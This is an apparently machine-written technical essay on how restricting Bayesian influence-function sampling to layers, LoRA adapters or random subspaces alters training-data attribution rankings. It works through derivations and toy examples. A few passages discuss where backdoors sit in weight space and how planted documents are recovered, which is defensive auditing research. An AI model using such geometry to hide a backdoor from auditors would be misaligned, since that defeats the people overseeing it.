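# Does sampling only a low-rank subspace of a model's weights distort Bayesian data attribution?

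## How Bayesian data attribution works and what a subspace leaves out

Training data attribution scores the examples in a model's training set by their effect on something the model does. Auditors can use it when a model has produced an output it should not have and the training set is far too large to read. The attribution method ranks the documents, and the auditor reads down the ranking until they find the likely source or run out of time. The query is the output under investigation, along with the input that prompted it.

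Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, built such a ranking for a harmless behavior of chat models, declining questions that have no reliable answer. One query asks how long it will be before artificial intelligence takes over the world. A human reader can easily see its connection to one of the training examples that scored as helpful, a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the training response declines because Alice is fictional.

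Bayesian data attribution scores training examples by making small random changes to the model's weights and measuring how the losses change. An example gets a high score if its loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on the query. Changing every weight in a model with billions of them takes a lot of compute, so practitioners often change only a few layers, a small adapter, or a modest number of directions in weight space. The question is whether an auditor who samples only a small subspace would end up reading the same top-ranked documents and, if not, whether the documents would be worse.

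### From influence functions to a covariance

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, start from a thought experiment. Count one training example slightly more than the rest, retrain, and see how far the query's loss moves. (The loss is the number that training pushes down; it is low when the model gives the right text a high probability.) Write $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on training example $i$ at weights $w$, and $\ell_q(w)$ for the loss on the query. Give each example a multiplier $a_i$, normally 1, so that training minimises $\sum_i a_i \ell_i(w)$. At the minimum $w_0$ the gradient of that sum is zero, and it has to stay zero as $a_i$ changes. Differentiating gives

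$$g_i + H\,\frac{dw_0}{da_i} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\ell_q}{da_i} = -\,g_q^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ and $g_q$ are the gradients of the two losses at $w_0$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the summed training loss. The right-hand side is the classical influence function. A negative value means that extra weight on the example lowers the query's loss.

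$H^{-1}$ is hard to use with neural networks. A model with 2.8 billion weights has a Hessian with roughly eight quintillion entries, and it usually has no inverse because many changes to the weights leave the training loss unchanged. Attribution methods therefore use approximations. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer's curvature separately and builds it from two much smaller matrices that are easy to invert. It handles only linear and convolutional layers, and needs a compute-intensive fitting phase before it can score anything. TRAK (tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel) linearises the model's output and randomly projects each example's gradient onto far fewer dimensions. It then reweights the projected gradients by an approximate inverse covariance matrix and averages the scores over several models.

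The Bayesian version, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, adapted to single trained networks, avoids the inverse. It replaces the one best set of weights with a posterior, a distribution over weights that favours low training loss:

$$p_a(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_k a_k \ell_k(w)\Big)\,\pi(w),$$

where $\pi$ is a prior. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) is the derivative of the query's expected loss under this posterior with respect to $a_i$, taken where all the multipliers equal 1. The expected loss is a ratio of two integrals. Differentiating either of them brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$, and the quotient rule does the rest:

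$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\int \ell_q\, e^{-\sum_k a_k\ell_k}\,\pi\,dw}{\int e^{-\sum_k a_k\ell_k}\,\pi\,dw} \;=\; -\mathbb{E}[\ell_i\ell_q] + \mathbb{E}[\ell_i]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_q] \;=\; -\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_q).$$

So the response to a hypothetical change in the training data equals a covariance under the posterior for the actual data. From here on, "covariance score" means the BIF without its minus sign, so a larger score means the example lowers the query's loss more.

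*Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) proves a general form of the identity and traces variants back to 1986. The proof requires only the mild condition that the derivative and the integral can be swapped. The theorem covers any starting distribution over the weights, including one in which most weights are fixed. A score from a restricted posterior is therefore the exact derivative of the query's expected loss when only the chosen weights can respond to the extra emphasis, though this doesn't establish whether an auditor should want that derivative.

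### From draws to scores

A posterior over all possible weights is out of reach for a large network, and most of it would describe models other than the one under audit. Kreer and colleagues use a local posterior, which a quadratic penalty holds near the trained weights:

$$p_\gamma(w) \propto \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_k \ell_k(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2\Big).$$

The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how tightly. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how much the training loss counts. (With $\beta$ in place the derivative above picks up a factor of $\beta$, the same for every example, so no ranking changes.)

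To draw weights from this distribution they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which amounts to ordinary minibatch training with noise added and a spring pulling back to the start. With $n$ training examples, a random minibatch $B$ of $m$ of them and a step size $\epsilon$, each step is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in B}\nabla\ell_k(w) + \gamma\,(w-w_0)\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\epsilon).$$

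Several independent chains start from $w_0$. At each retained draw, the researchers run the model on every training example being scored and every query, and record the losses. This gives each example and query a loss trace, with one number per draw. The covariance score for a pair is the sample covariance of their two traces, calculated by subtracting each trace's mean, multiplying the results draw by draw, summing the products, and dividing by the number of draws minus one. For their word-level study of Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, Kreer and colleagues ran five chains of 1,000 draws each, varying only the attention weights.

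Forward passes take most of the compute, and sampling fewer weights reduces that compute only a little. The model must process every example at every draw regardless of which weights moved, although computations below the lowest moving layer need to be done only once. Restricting the sampler does save the gradients, noise and memory that the fixed weights would otherwise require. It also gives the sampler a smaller space to explore, which may matter more, since sampler error is a problem even when every weight moves.

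### The link to damped influence

If the local posterior were a Gaussian, one could work the score out by hand. The Laplace approximation makes it one, centred on $w_0$ with covariance $\Sigma = (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$. Expand each loss around $w_0$ in powers of $\Delta = w - w_0$:

$$\ell_i(w) \approx \ell_i(w_0) + g_i^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_i\,\Delta,$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of that single example's loss, and do the same for the query. Terms of odd and even order do not covary under a symmetric Gaussian. That leaves

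$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_q) \;\approx\; g_q^\top \Sigma\, g_i \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H_q\,\Sigma\, H_i\,\Sigma\big) + \dots$$

With $\beta = 1$, the leading term is the classical influence function with its sign flipped and $H + \gamma I$ in place of $H$. Practitioners had long added a multiple of the identity to the Hessian just to make it invertible, which they call damping. The localisation strength $\gamma$ plays the same role.

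Kreer and colleagues write out the trace term only for the undamped case, with $H^{-1}$ in place of $\Sigma$, but the same calculation applies here. The trace term links examples whose losses curve in the same directions, even where their gradients do not overlap. It should matter most when the model already fits an example closely and the gradient is small. It shrinks faster than the leading term as the training set grows. Pairing a linear term with a cubic one gives another correction of the same order.

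How far to trust all this is less clear. Kreer and colleagues say outright that the assumption behind the undamped Laplace approximation fails for deep networks. Damping guarantees that the Gaussian exists, though not that it resembles the real local posterior. The formula is still the best available guide to what a subspace leaves out, because the leading term splits into one contribution per direction. Let $v_k$ be the eigenvectors of $H$ and $\lambda_k$ the curvatures along them. Then

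$$g_q^\top\Sigma\, g_i = \sum_k \frac{(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_i\cdot v_k)}{\beta\lambda_k+\gamma}.$$

In a sharp direction, where the training loss rises steeply, $\lambda_k$ is large and the contribution gets a small multiplier. In a flat direction, the multiplier is close to $1/\gamma$. For example, if $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 100$ and the sharp direction has curvature 10,000, the same gradient overlap contributes about a hundred times more in a flat direction than in the sharp one. The effect of a restriction can therefore depend as much on which directions it drops as on how many.

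### Covariance or correlation

Some examples have losses that vary widely when the weights change. Their covariances with nearly all other examples are large, so they can fill the top of the ranking for any query. Mislabelled examples seem to behave this way. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 of the labels deliberately wrong. The average loss variance was 2.14 for the mislabelled images and 1.11 for the rest.

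The usual remedy is to divide the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives the Pearson correlation between the loss traces. Kreer and colleagues do this for their qualitative comparisons. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) also do it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They use the same sampling to flag suspicious inputs, and found that the anomalous ones had inflated loss variance. For a single query, only dividing by the training example's standard deviation can change the ranking, because the query's standard deviation is the same for every example.

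Dividing the covariance by the two losses' standard deviations, however, discards the size of the effect. The covariance is the derivative of an expected loss, so it measures how much extra weight on an example would help. The correlation measures only how closely the two losses move together, so an example with a tiny but perfectly aligned effect can outrank one with a big, noisier effect. Restricting the weights changes the variances as well as the covariance, so it may affect covariance and correlation rankings to different degrees.

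### Four ways to move fewer weights

Most restrictions have the form $w = w_0 + Pz$, where $z$ holds the few numbers that vary and the columns of $P$ are the directions in which the weights may move.

The simplest choice is a subset of layers, or of parts of layers, so that each column of $P$ picks out one weight. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, sampled one attention head at a time in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and measured how each token's loss covaried with the model's overall loss. A single shared pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in these scores across the eight heads of the first layer, and 99% in the second. This is only limited support for sampling one part of a model and skipping the others, because overall loss is a very broad query and the shared pattern may reflect little more than some tokens being more sensitive than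 others. An auditor's query is narrow, and the differences relevant to it may lie in the remaining few per cent.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, so only $B$ and $A$ vary. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ contain 131,072 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the full matrix. LoRA does not quite fit the formula above, because the weights depend on the product of two matrices that both vary. Small changes to $B$ and $A$ move the weights within a roughly linear subspace, but that subspace depends on the current values of $B$ and $A$. The quadratic penalty also usually applies to $B$ and $A$ themselves, so the same $\gamma$ has a different effect than it does for full weights.

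For a random linear subspace, the columns of $P$ are drawn at random, independently of the data and the curvature, so the subspace is not biased toward sharp or flat directions. This closely resembles TRAK's random projection, but TRAK computes the full gradients and then compresses them, whereas here the weights themselves can change only within the subspace.

One can also choose the subspace deliberately, using the sharpest directions of the Hessian or the main directions in which the weights moved during training, to capture a lot with few dimensions. The sharpest directions call for some caution because they have the smallest multipliers in the score's sum over directions, though they may still be worth including if the gradients along them are large enough. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, must lie mostly in flat directions, because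 a mechanism in sharp ones would damage the model's normal performance and so reveal the backdoor. If they are right, a subspace of sharp directions would do worst on the behaviours that an auditor most wants to trace.

### Three meanings of "distort"

Judging whether a restriction distorts the scores requires an undistorted reference. There are three candidates, and a restricted ranking can compare well with one and badly with another.

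The narrowest comparison is between the subspace score and the score from sampling every weight, with the same model, query and settings. It isolates the effect of the restriction but treats the full-weight ranking as correct, which is doubtful. Adam and colleagues found that $\gamma$ alone changes which images count as neighbours. Neighbours tended to share a colour when $\gamma$ was low and a place in the hierarchy of object categories when it was high. They also found that noise in the unembedding weights, the final layer that turns internal activity into scores for each label, could make the losses of all images with one label rise and fall together. The effect was so strong that ten SGLD steps on an untrained model recovered the labels perfectly. Holding that layer fixed would produce scores that disagree with the full-weight ones but are probably better.

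Retraining provides an independent check on attribution scores: researchers remove some data, train again, and measure how the model's behaviour on the query changes. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) did this in a tiny linear network that learned facts about animals and plants. Leaving out one item at a time changed the loss in a pattern similar to the BIF's. Retraining once per example takes too much compute for larger models, so researchers retrain on random subsets of the training data and calculate the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. It is usually calculated across subsets for one query at a time, but Kreer and colleagues calculate it across queries within each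 of 100 subsets and then average the results.

A low LDS is hard to attribute to the subspace alone. Kreer and colleagues found that the score varied substantially between random seeds for every method they repeated, and they leave open whether the problem lies with the LDS or with influence functions in general. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, treats influence in neural networks as the trained model's response to extra weight on an example, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it. Luo and colleagues deleted or double-weighted the examples ranked highest by EK-FAC scores and retrained four language models. The effects were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction. But rewriting the responses in those same examples shifted behaviour reliably, and by more than rewriting the responses in random ones. The ranking had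 found examples that mattered, which a test based on deletion would have missed.

The remaining comparison is with a known source. Someone plants documents that teach the model an odd behaviour, trains it, and then checks whether attribution finds them. The natural measure is recall at $k$, the fraction of planted documents that appear in the top $k$ of the ranking. If thirty of fifty planted documents are in the top 200, recall at 200 is 60%.

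This is much closer to the auditor's job than the LDS is, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a training set has a million documents whose true effects on the query have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, plus fifty planted documents with an effect of 10 each, and that effects add up. In random half-size subsets, the planted documents account for about 0.5% of the variance in the outcome. A method that scored every ordinary document perfectly but gave all fifty planted ones a zero would have an LDS above 0.99, and the auditor would find none of them. If a method instead scored only the planted documents correctly and gave the rest a zero, its LDS would be about 0.07, even though it would rank all fifty at the top of the list.

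## What holding most weights fixed does to the scores

If the local posterior is roughly Gaussian, restricting the sampler changes the scores only by replacing the covariance matrix of the weights with a smaller one. Comparing the two matrices shows how and when a restriction can reorder a ranking.

### The restricted covariance

Let $M = \beta H + \gamma I$, so that the full-weight covariance under the Laplace approximation is $\Sigma = M^{-1}$. Moving the weights by $\Delta$ from their trained values lowers the log probability by $\tfrac12\Delta^\top M\Delta$. A restricted sampler can only make moves of the form $\Delta = Pz$, which cost $\tfrac12 z^\top (P^\top M P)z$. So $z$ is Gaussian with covariance $(P^\top M P)^{-1}$, and the weights have covariance

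$$\Sigma_P = P\,(P^\top M P)^{-1}P^\top .$$

The full-weight score for example $i$ is $g_q^\top \Sigma\, g_i$, and the restricted score is $g_q^\top \Sigma_P\, g_i$. Any set of columns that spans the same subspace gives the same $\Sigma_P$.

The restriction leaves out $D = \Sigma - \Sigma_P$. To see what sort of matrix this is, multiply it on both sides by the square root of $M$:

$$M^{1/2} D\, M^{1/2} = I - M^{1/2}P\,(P^\top M P)^{-1}P^\top M^{1/2}.$$

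The matrix after the minus sign is symmetric and equal to its own square, so it is an orthogonal projection. The identity minus an orthogonal projection is also an orthogonal projection, so $D$ is positive semidefinite, meaning $v^\top D v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$.

When $v$ is a single example's gradient, the result implies that, to leading order, restricting the sampler can only reduce the variance of that example's loss. But a score involves two different gradients, and $g_q^\top D\, g_i$ can have either sign, so an individual score can fall, rise or change sign.

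$D$ is also the covariance that a sampler would produce if it moved only in the complementary directions, those $v$ with $P^\top M v = 0$. The full-weight score is therefore the sum of two attribution scores, one from each subspace. The auditor sees only one of these scores, and the two need not agree.

Holding weights fixed can raise or lower an attribution score, so the error is harder to correct than when a restricted posterior is used to measure a model's uncertainty. There the quantity measured is a variance, and leaving weights out always underestimates it, so researchers can try to correct for the error. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2020) restores some of the lost variance by multiplying the prior precision, which plays the part of $\gamma$, by the fraction of weights sampled.

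### Fixing weights is different from averaging over them

Suppose a model has two weights and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both weights together increases the loss a lot, but raising one while lowering the other increases it only a little because the two changes nearly cancel. When both weights can vary, the first has a variance of $1/(1-0.81)$, or 5.26. Fixing the second at its trained value reduces that variance to 1, because the second weight can no longer offset changes in the first.

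A restricted sampler conditions on the fixed weights. Marginalising would instead let those weights vary and average over their values. This would preserve the variance of 5.26, but it requires knowing how those weights vary, which the restriction was meant to avoid calculating.

Conditional and marginal covariances are easy to confuse. Daxberger and colleagues invert the block of the curvature matrix that belongs to the chosen weights, which gives the conditional covariance. *Laplace Redux* (2021), a guide to Laplace methods for neural networks, describes the subnetwork covariance as the full covariance with zeros in the positions of the fixed weights, which is the marginal covariance. For the first weight in this example, the conditional variance is 1 and the marginal variance is 5.26.

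Conditioning can reverse a ranking even if the query's gradient lies entirely in the weights left free. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0) and two training examples have gradients (1, 1) and (0.5, 0). With both weights free, their scores are 0.53 and 2.63. The first example scores low because its gradient on the second weight offsets most of its gradient on the first. With the second weight fixed, that offset disappears and the scores become 1 and 0.5. Using the marginal covariance padded with zeros also reverses the ranking, giving scores of 5.26 and 2.63.

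How much this matters in a real network depends on how strongly the curvature couples the sampled weights to the fixed ones. Under EK-FAC's layer-by-layer approximation, fixing whole layers would only drop those layers' own contributions to the score. But adjacent layers feed into each other, so changes in one can probably compensate for some changes in the next. Kreer and colleagues usually sampled only the attention weights of their language models, but they also sampled the feed-forward layers for their scaling comparison with EK-FAC.

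### A source that disappears from the top

If the subspace is spanned by Hessian eigenvectors, the sampled directions are not coupled to the dropped ones, and the restricted score is the full sum without the terms for the dropped directions. Omitting those terms can still prevent an auditor from finding the document they are looking for.

Take a model with three directions, whose curvatures are 99, 9 and 0. Let $\beta = \gamma = 1$, so that $M$ has 100, 10 and 1 on its diagonal. The query's gradient is (10, 2, 2). An ordinary training document has gradient (10, 1, 0), and the document that caused the behaviour has gradient (1, 1, 2). With all three directions free, the scores are

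$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{100}{100}+\frac{2}{10}+\frac{0}{1} = 1.2, \qquad \text{source: } \frac{10}{100}+\frac{2}{10}+\frac{4}{1} = 4.3 .$$

If the auditor samples only the two sharpest directions, each sum loses its last term. The ordinary document's sum stays at 1.2, while the source's falls to 0.3. Dividing by the standard deviations doesn't correct this, as the correlations in the table show.

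| Setting | Ordinary, covariance | Source, covariance | Ordinary, correlation | Source, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$, all three directions | 1.2 | 4.3 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| $\gamma = 1$, two sharpest | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| $\gamma = 100$, all three directions | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| $\gamma = 100$, two sharpest | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The dropped direction holds less than 4% of the query's gradient energy, but it accounts for 74% of the variance in the query's loss and 93% of the source's score because the training loss does not constrain the weights in that direction. Sampling only a subspace that captures 96% of the query's gradient energy can therefore still place the source below an ordinary document in the ranking. Cases like this are to be expected if Keenan and colleagues are right about backdoors.

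Lowering $\gamma$ to make up for the lost variance would not help here. Even at $\gamma = 0$, the two restricted scores are 1.23 and 0.32, because rescaling the sharp directions cannot recover an overlap in the flat direction.

Selecting the directions with the most posterior variance would work better in this example, because it would keep the flat direction. Daxberger and colleagues choose individual weights in roughly this way. But when they estimated the variances for an image classifier with a diagonal Laplace approximation, they found that this rule selected weights attached to dead units, whose gradients were zero at every training point. These weights have high variance because they have no effect. A direction adds to a covariance score only if it has some variance and both gradients have a component along it, so these weights would add nothing to the scores.

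At $\gamma = 100$, the full-weight and restricted rankings agree, but both put the ordinary document first. The strong penalty has shrunk the flat direction's variance from 1 to 0.01, so that direction contributes little even to the full-weight score. In this example, the full-weight score favours the source only when $\gamma$ is below about 4.6. An evaluation that measured only agreement with full-weight scores would give the restriction the top rating at $\gamma = 100$, even though the auditor would still read the wrong document first.

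### When the order is sure to survive

Suppose example 1 outranks example 2 in the restricted ranking. The full-weight gap between them is the restricted gap plus $g_q^\top D\,(g_1 - g_2)$. Because $D$ is positive semidefinite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each missing piece:

$$|g_q^\top D\, g_i| \le \sqrt{g_q^\top D\, g_q}\;\sqrt{g_i^\top D\, g_i}.$$

So the order is certain to survive if

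$$g_q^\top \Sigma_P\,(g_1-g_2) \;>\; \sqrt{g_q^\top D\, g_q}\,\Big(\sqrt{g_1^\top D\, g_1}+\sqrt{g_2^\top D\, g_2}\Big).$$

Each quantity under a square root is a loss variance that the restriction leaves out. If the query's loss barely depends on the fixed directions, the right-hand side is small regardless of how the training examples' losses depend on them.

In the three-direction example with $\gamma = 1$, the restricted gap is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 4, so the condition fails, as expected. With $\gamma = 100$, the gap is 0.45 and the right-hand side is 0.04, so the condition holds and the order is preserved.

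The condition allows for the worst case, in which the missing pieces line up exactly against the restricted ranking, so many rankings will hold without meeting it. Checking it also takes some knowledge of the full-weight variances. An auditor could get these from a shorter full-weight run, with forward passes only on the query and a shortlist of documents, but this run would miss any source that the restricted ranking had left off the shortlist.

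There is a bound that needs no full-weight sampling. If the Hessian has no negative curvature, no direction can have a variance above $1/\gamma$, and so

$$g^\top D\, g \;\le\; \frac{\|g\|^2}{\gamma} - g^\top \Sigma_P\, g .$$

This takes one full gradient per example plus the restricted variance, but it is loose. In the $\gamma = 100$ example, it raises the right-hand side of the order condition from 0.04 to 0.68. That is above the gap of 0.45, so the condition no longer guarantees the order, even though the order is preserved.

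### What an adapter can see

LoRA implementations usually multiply the product $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor $s$. At rank $r$, $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Let $G$ be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the whole weight matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient is $sGA^\top$ for $B$ and $sB^\top G$ for $A$, as *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) sets out.

An auditor might attach a new adapter to a trained model just to reduce the number of weights to sample. The standard initialization sets $B = 0$ and $A$ to random values, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. At that point, the gradient for $A$ is zero for every example, and the gradient for $B$ contains only the part of the full weight gradient $G$ that lies along the rows of $A$. Those rows span $r$ random directions out of $d_{\text{in}}$, the width of the layer's input. If $A$ was drawn independently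 of the gradient, these directions capture on average a fraction $r/d_{\text{in}}$ of the gradient's squared norm. For rank 16 and an input width of 4,096, that is 0.4%.

Such a small share need not ruin the ranking, because the order is unchanged if every score shrinks by the same factor. Whether random directions shrink the scores nearly evenly is a general question about random projections. Drawing more samples with the same $A$ will not recover the missing 99.6%. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) shows that training with $A$ frozen is equivalent to training the whole matrix after multiplying every gradient by $s^2A^\top A$, so every step is limited to the same few directions. Training $A$ too may not change much at first. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training by Various-Grained Low-Rank Projection of Gradients* (2025) restates a theorem that, from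 this initialization and with a small enough learning rate, training both factors approximately confines the weight changes to the space of the initial $A$.

Averaging over many different $A$s works much better. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, consider a prior that draws both factors at random around zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry. The entries of $BA$ are then uncorrelated, each with variance $r\sigma^4$. To leading order, this acts like equal, independent noise on every weight in the matrix, and the covariance between two outputs is proportional to the inner product of their full gradients. Chains that each start from a different random $A$ should therefore recover directions that any single chain misses, at least where the training loss is flat enough for the prior to dominate.

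The same result helps convert a penalty on the factors into one on the weights. If $\gamma$ acts on the entries of both factors, centred on zero, then $\sigma^2 = 1/\gamma$ and each weight in the matrix has variance $r/\gamma^2$ (taking $s = 1$). At rank 16, a $\gamma$ of 100 on the factors corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 625 on the weights, and doubling the factor penalty quadruples the corresponding weight penalty. Comparing a LoRA ranking with a full-weight one at the same nominal $\gamma$ would therefore mix up the effects of the subspace and of much stronger damping.

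### Adapters that have already been trained

Once training has made $B$ non-zero, small changes to both factors change the matrix by approximately $s(\delta_B A + B\,\delta_A)$. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) describes this as compression from two sides, with $A$ selecting directions on the input side and $B$ on the output side. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives the dimension of the space of such changes as $r(d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{in}} - r)$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, this is 130,816, or 0.78% of the number of entries in the matrix. An unrelated gradient would therefore have about twice as much of its energy in the reachable space as it would at the standard initialization. Gradients from the adapter's training data should have considerably more, since they shaped $A$ and $B$.

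An adapter's rank may still overstate the number of directions in which it substantially changes the weights. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small with adapters of rank 128, which allowed each update to have rank up to 256. With the common optimiser AdamW, the updates had nearly that rank, but most of their energy was in far fewer directions. If the finished factors are similarly concentrated, a sampler that perturbs them will also mostly move the weights in those few directions.

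When developers fine-tuned the model with LoRA and the auditor suspects the fine-tuning data, there is a reasonable case for preferring the restricted score. The base weights were fixed during that training, so a derivative that lets only the adapter change is closer to what would have happened with different data than one that lets every weight change. This argument doesn't apply to behaviour that came from pretraining.

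There is another difficulty, which affects new and trained adapters alike. For any invertible $r$-by-$r$ matrix $R$, the factors $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ have exactly the same product as $B$ and $A$. The network is identical, but the quadratic penalty on the factors is not. Where the training loss is flat, sampling both factors gives a score of roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{\gamma}\Big(\langle G_qA^\top,\, G_iA^\top\rangle + \langle B^\top G_q,\, B^\top G_i\rangle\Big),$$

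where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Now double $B$ and halve $A$. The model computes the same thing as before, but the first term is a quarter of its old size and the second is four times as large. Suppose the two terms are 3 and 1 for one document and 1 and 2 for another, so the first document leads by 4 to 3. After the rescaling it trails by 4.75 to 8.25.

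*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) makes use of a related effect. A Gaussian posterior that treats the factors' entries as independent breaks the symmetry, so fitting it picks out a preferred basis, which the method uses to decide which ranks to keep. In attribution this is a problem, because the ranking of training examples then depends on an arbitrary choice about how to store the adapter. Bayesian versions of LoRA nevertheless usually put the distribution on the factors. Lin, Guan and colleagues do so in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) for models with up to 30 billion parameters, but they aim for better-calibrated confidence and do not score training data.

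An auditor can avoid the problem by penalising the change in the product $sBA$ instead of the separate changes in $B$ and $A$, but would also need to adjust the sampler's noise to match. Full-weight sampling has the problem to some extent too, because ordinary attention layers contain products of matrices that can be rescaled in a similar way.

### Where the Gaussian algebra stops

All the formulas above treat the loss near the trained weights as a quadratic bowl, which is doubtful for deep networks. Keenan and colleagues offer their version of the eigenvector analysis only as geometric intuition. LoRA is a concrete case where the quadratic approximation fails.

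A statistical model can be singular because many different parameter settings produce the same distribution. Ferry and colleagues show that LoRA is singular in this way, since different choices of $B$ and $A$ can give the same model. When the adapter uses its full rank, 256 of the 131,072 numbers in the running example are redundant. At the standard start, where $B = 0$, all 65,536 numbers in $A$ can change without affecting the model. If the network is linearised, every low-rank change is detectable from the data, and the best adapter is zero, their formula gives the same complexity as an ordinary model with 65,472 parameters, about half the nominal count.

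Redundant directions do not distort the leading term of the score, because no example's loss changes along them and every gradient component there is zero. As the sampler drifts, however, the subspace shifts with $A$ and $B$, so no single matrix $\Sigma_P$ describes the whole run. The second-order term, intended as a correction, can even become the entire score. If both factors start at zero, both gradients vanish and so does the leading term, but the covariance that Kuśmierczyk and colleagues derive remains.

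Stopping training before it reaches a minimum causes a milder version of the problem. The local posterior is then centred away from the trained weights, and the restricted posterior has a different centre, so the two samplers evaluate each example's gradient at slightly different weights. Negative curvature can be worse. If the Hessian has a curvature below $-\gamma/\beta$ in some direction, the full-weight Gaussian doesn't exist, but a restricted one that avoids that direction may look well behaved.

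Even the rule that restriction only shrinks variance can fail, because holding one weight fixed can give another more freedom. A simple example is the training loss $\tfrac12 w_1^2w_2^2$, which has the product structure of an adapter, with both trained values at zero and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. If $w_2$ is fixed at zero, the loss is flat in $w_1$, which has a variance of 1. If both weights move, the loss pushes $w_1$ towards zero whenever $w_2$ is nonzero, and the variance of $w_1$ is about 0.72.

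The covariance identity still holds, because it does not assume a Gaussian. But the auditor can no longer rely on the algebra relating the restricted score to the full-weight one, including the guarantee about order. If some example's loss varies clearly more in a restricted run than in a full-weight run with the same penalty on the weights, then either the samplers have not converged or the Gaussian formulas do not describe that model.

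## How many random dimensions are enough

A fresh rank-16 adapter may capture only 0.4% of a gradient's energy. That is harmless if every score shrinks by the same factor, so it matters how evenly random directions shrink the scores. Researchers have studied this for methods such as TRAK, which compress gradients with random projections before computing scores. Sampling only a random subspace of the weights is mathematically the same as projecting the gradients when the training loss is quadratic.

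### Sampling in a random subspace compresses the gradients

Let $w = w_0 + Pz$ as before, where $P$ now has $m$ columns of independent random entries with mean zero and variance $1/m$. With this scaling, $P^\top$ compresses a gradient from $d$ numbers to $m$ and on average preserves its squared length. Each entry of $z$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision (inverse variance) $\lambda$. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar set-up to improve a network's predictions, with random directions through the trained weights and a Gaussian prior on the coordinates.

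Write $F = \beta H$ for the curvature of the training loss. The earlier algebra for restricted samplers carries over, except that the penalty now acts on $z$ directly. So $z$ has covariance $(P^\top F P + \lambda I)^{-1}$, and the covariance score is

$$(P^\top g_q)^\top\,(P^\top F P + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(P^\top g_i).$$

A projection method calculates the same number without sampling. It compresses the gradients and the curvature, adds damping, and inverts the resulting small matrix. Theorems about compressed gradients therefore apply to the leading term of a random-subspace posterior, but not to the trace term.

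*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) works out how large $m$ has to be. It replaces the Hessian with a matrix $F$ that has no negative curvature, such as the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average of $g_i g_i^\top$ over the training examples. Using the average instead of the sum doesn't change any ranking if the damping is also divided by the number of training examples.

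### Preserving distances is not enough

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For $n$ vectors, it guarantees that a number of dimensions proportional to $\log(n)/\varepsilon^2$ preserves every pairwise distance to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. Because this number grows only logarithmically with $n$, even a million documents seem to need few dimensions. But an influence score also depends on an inverse, and Hu and colleagues point out that projection changes the matrix to be inverted.

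Suppose the training loss has curvature 1 in 5,000 directions and none in any other, and there is no damping. A gradient of length 1 along one of the 5,000 directions has a score of 1 with itself. If we compress everything to 2,000 dimensions, the gradient's squared length stays within a few per cent of 1, consistent with the lemma, but its score with itself falls to about 0.4. This happens because the curvature of 5,000 directions is now spread over only 2,000, which makes the curvature in each about 2.5 times as large.

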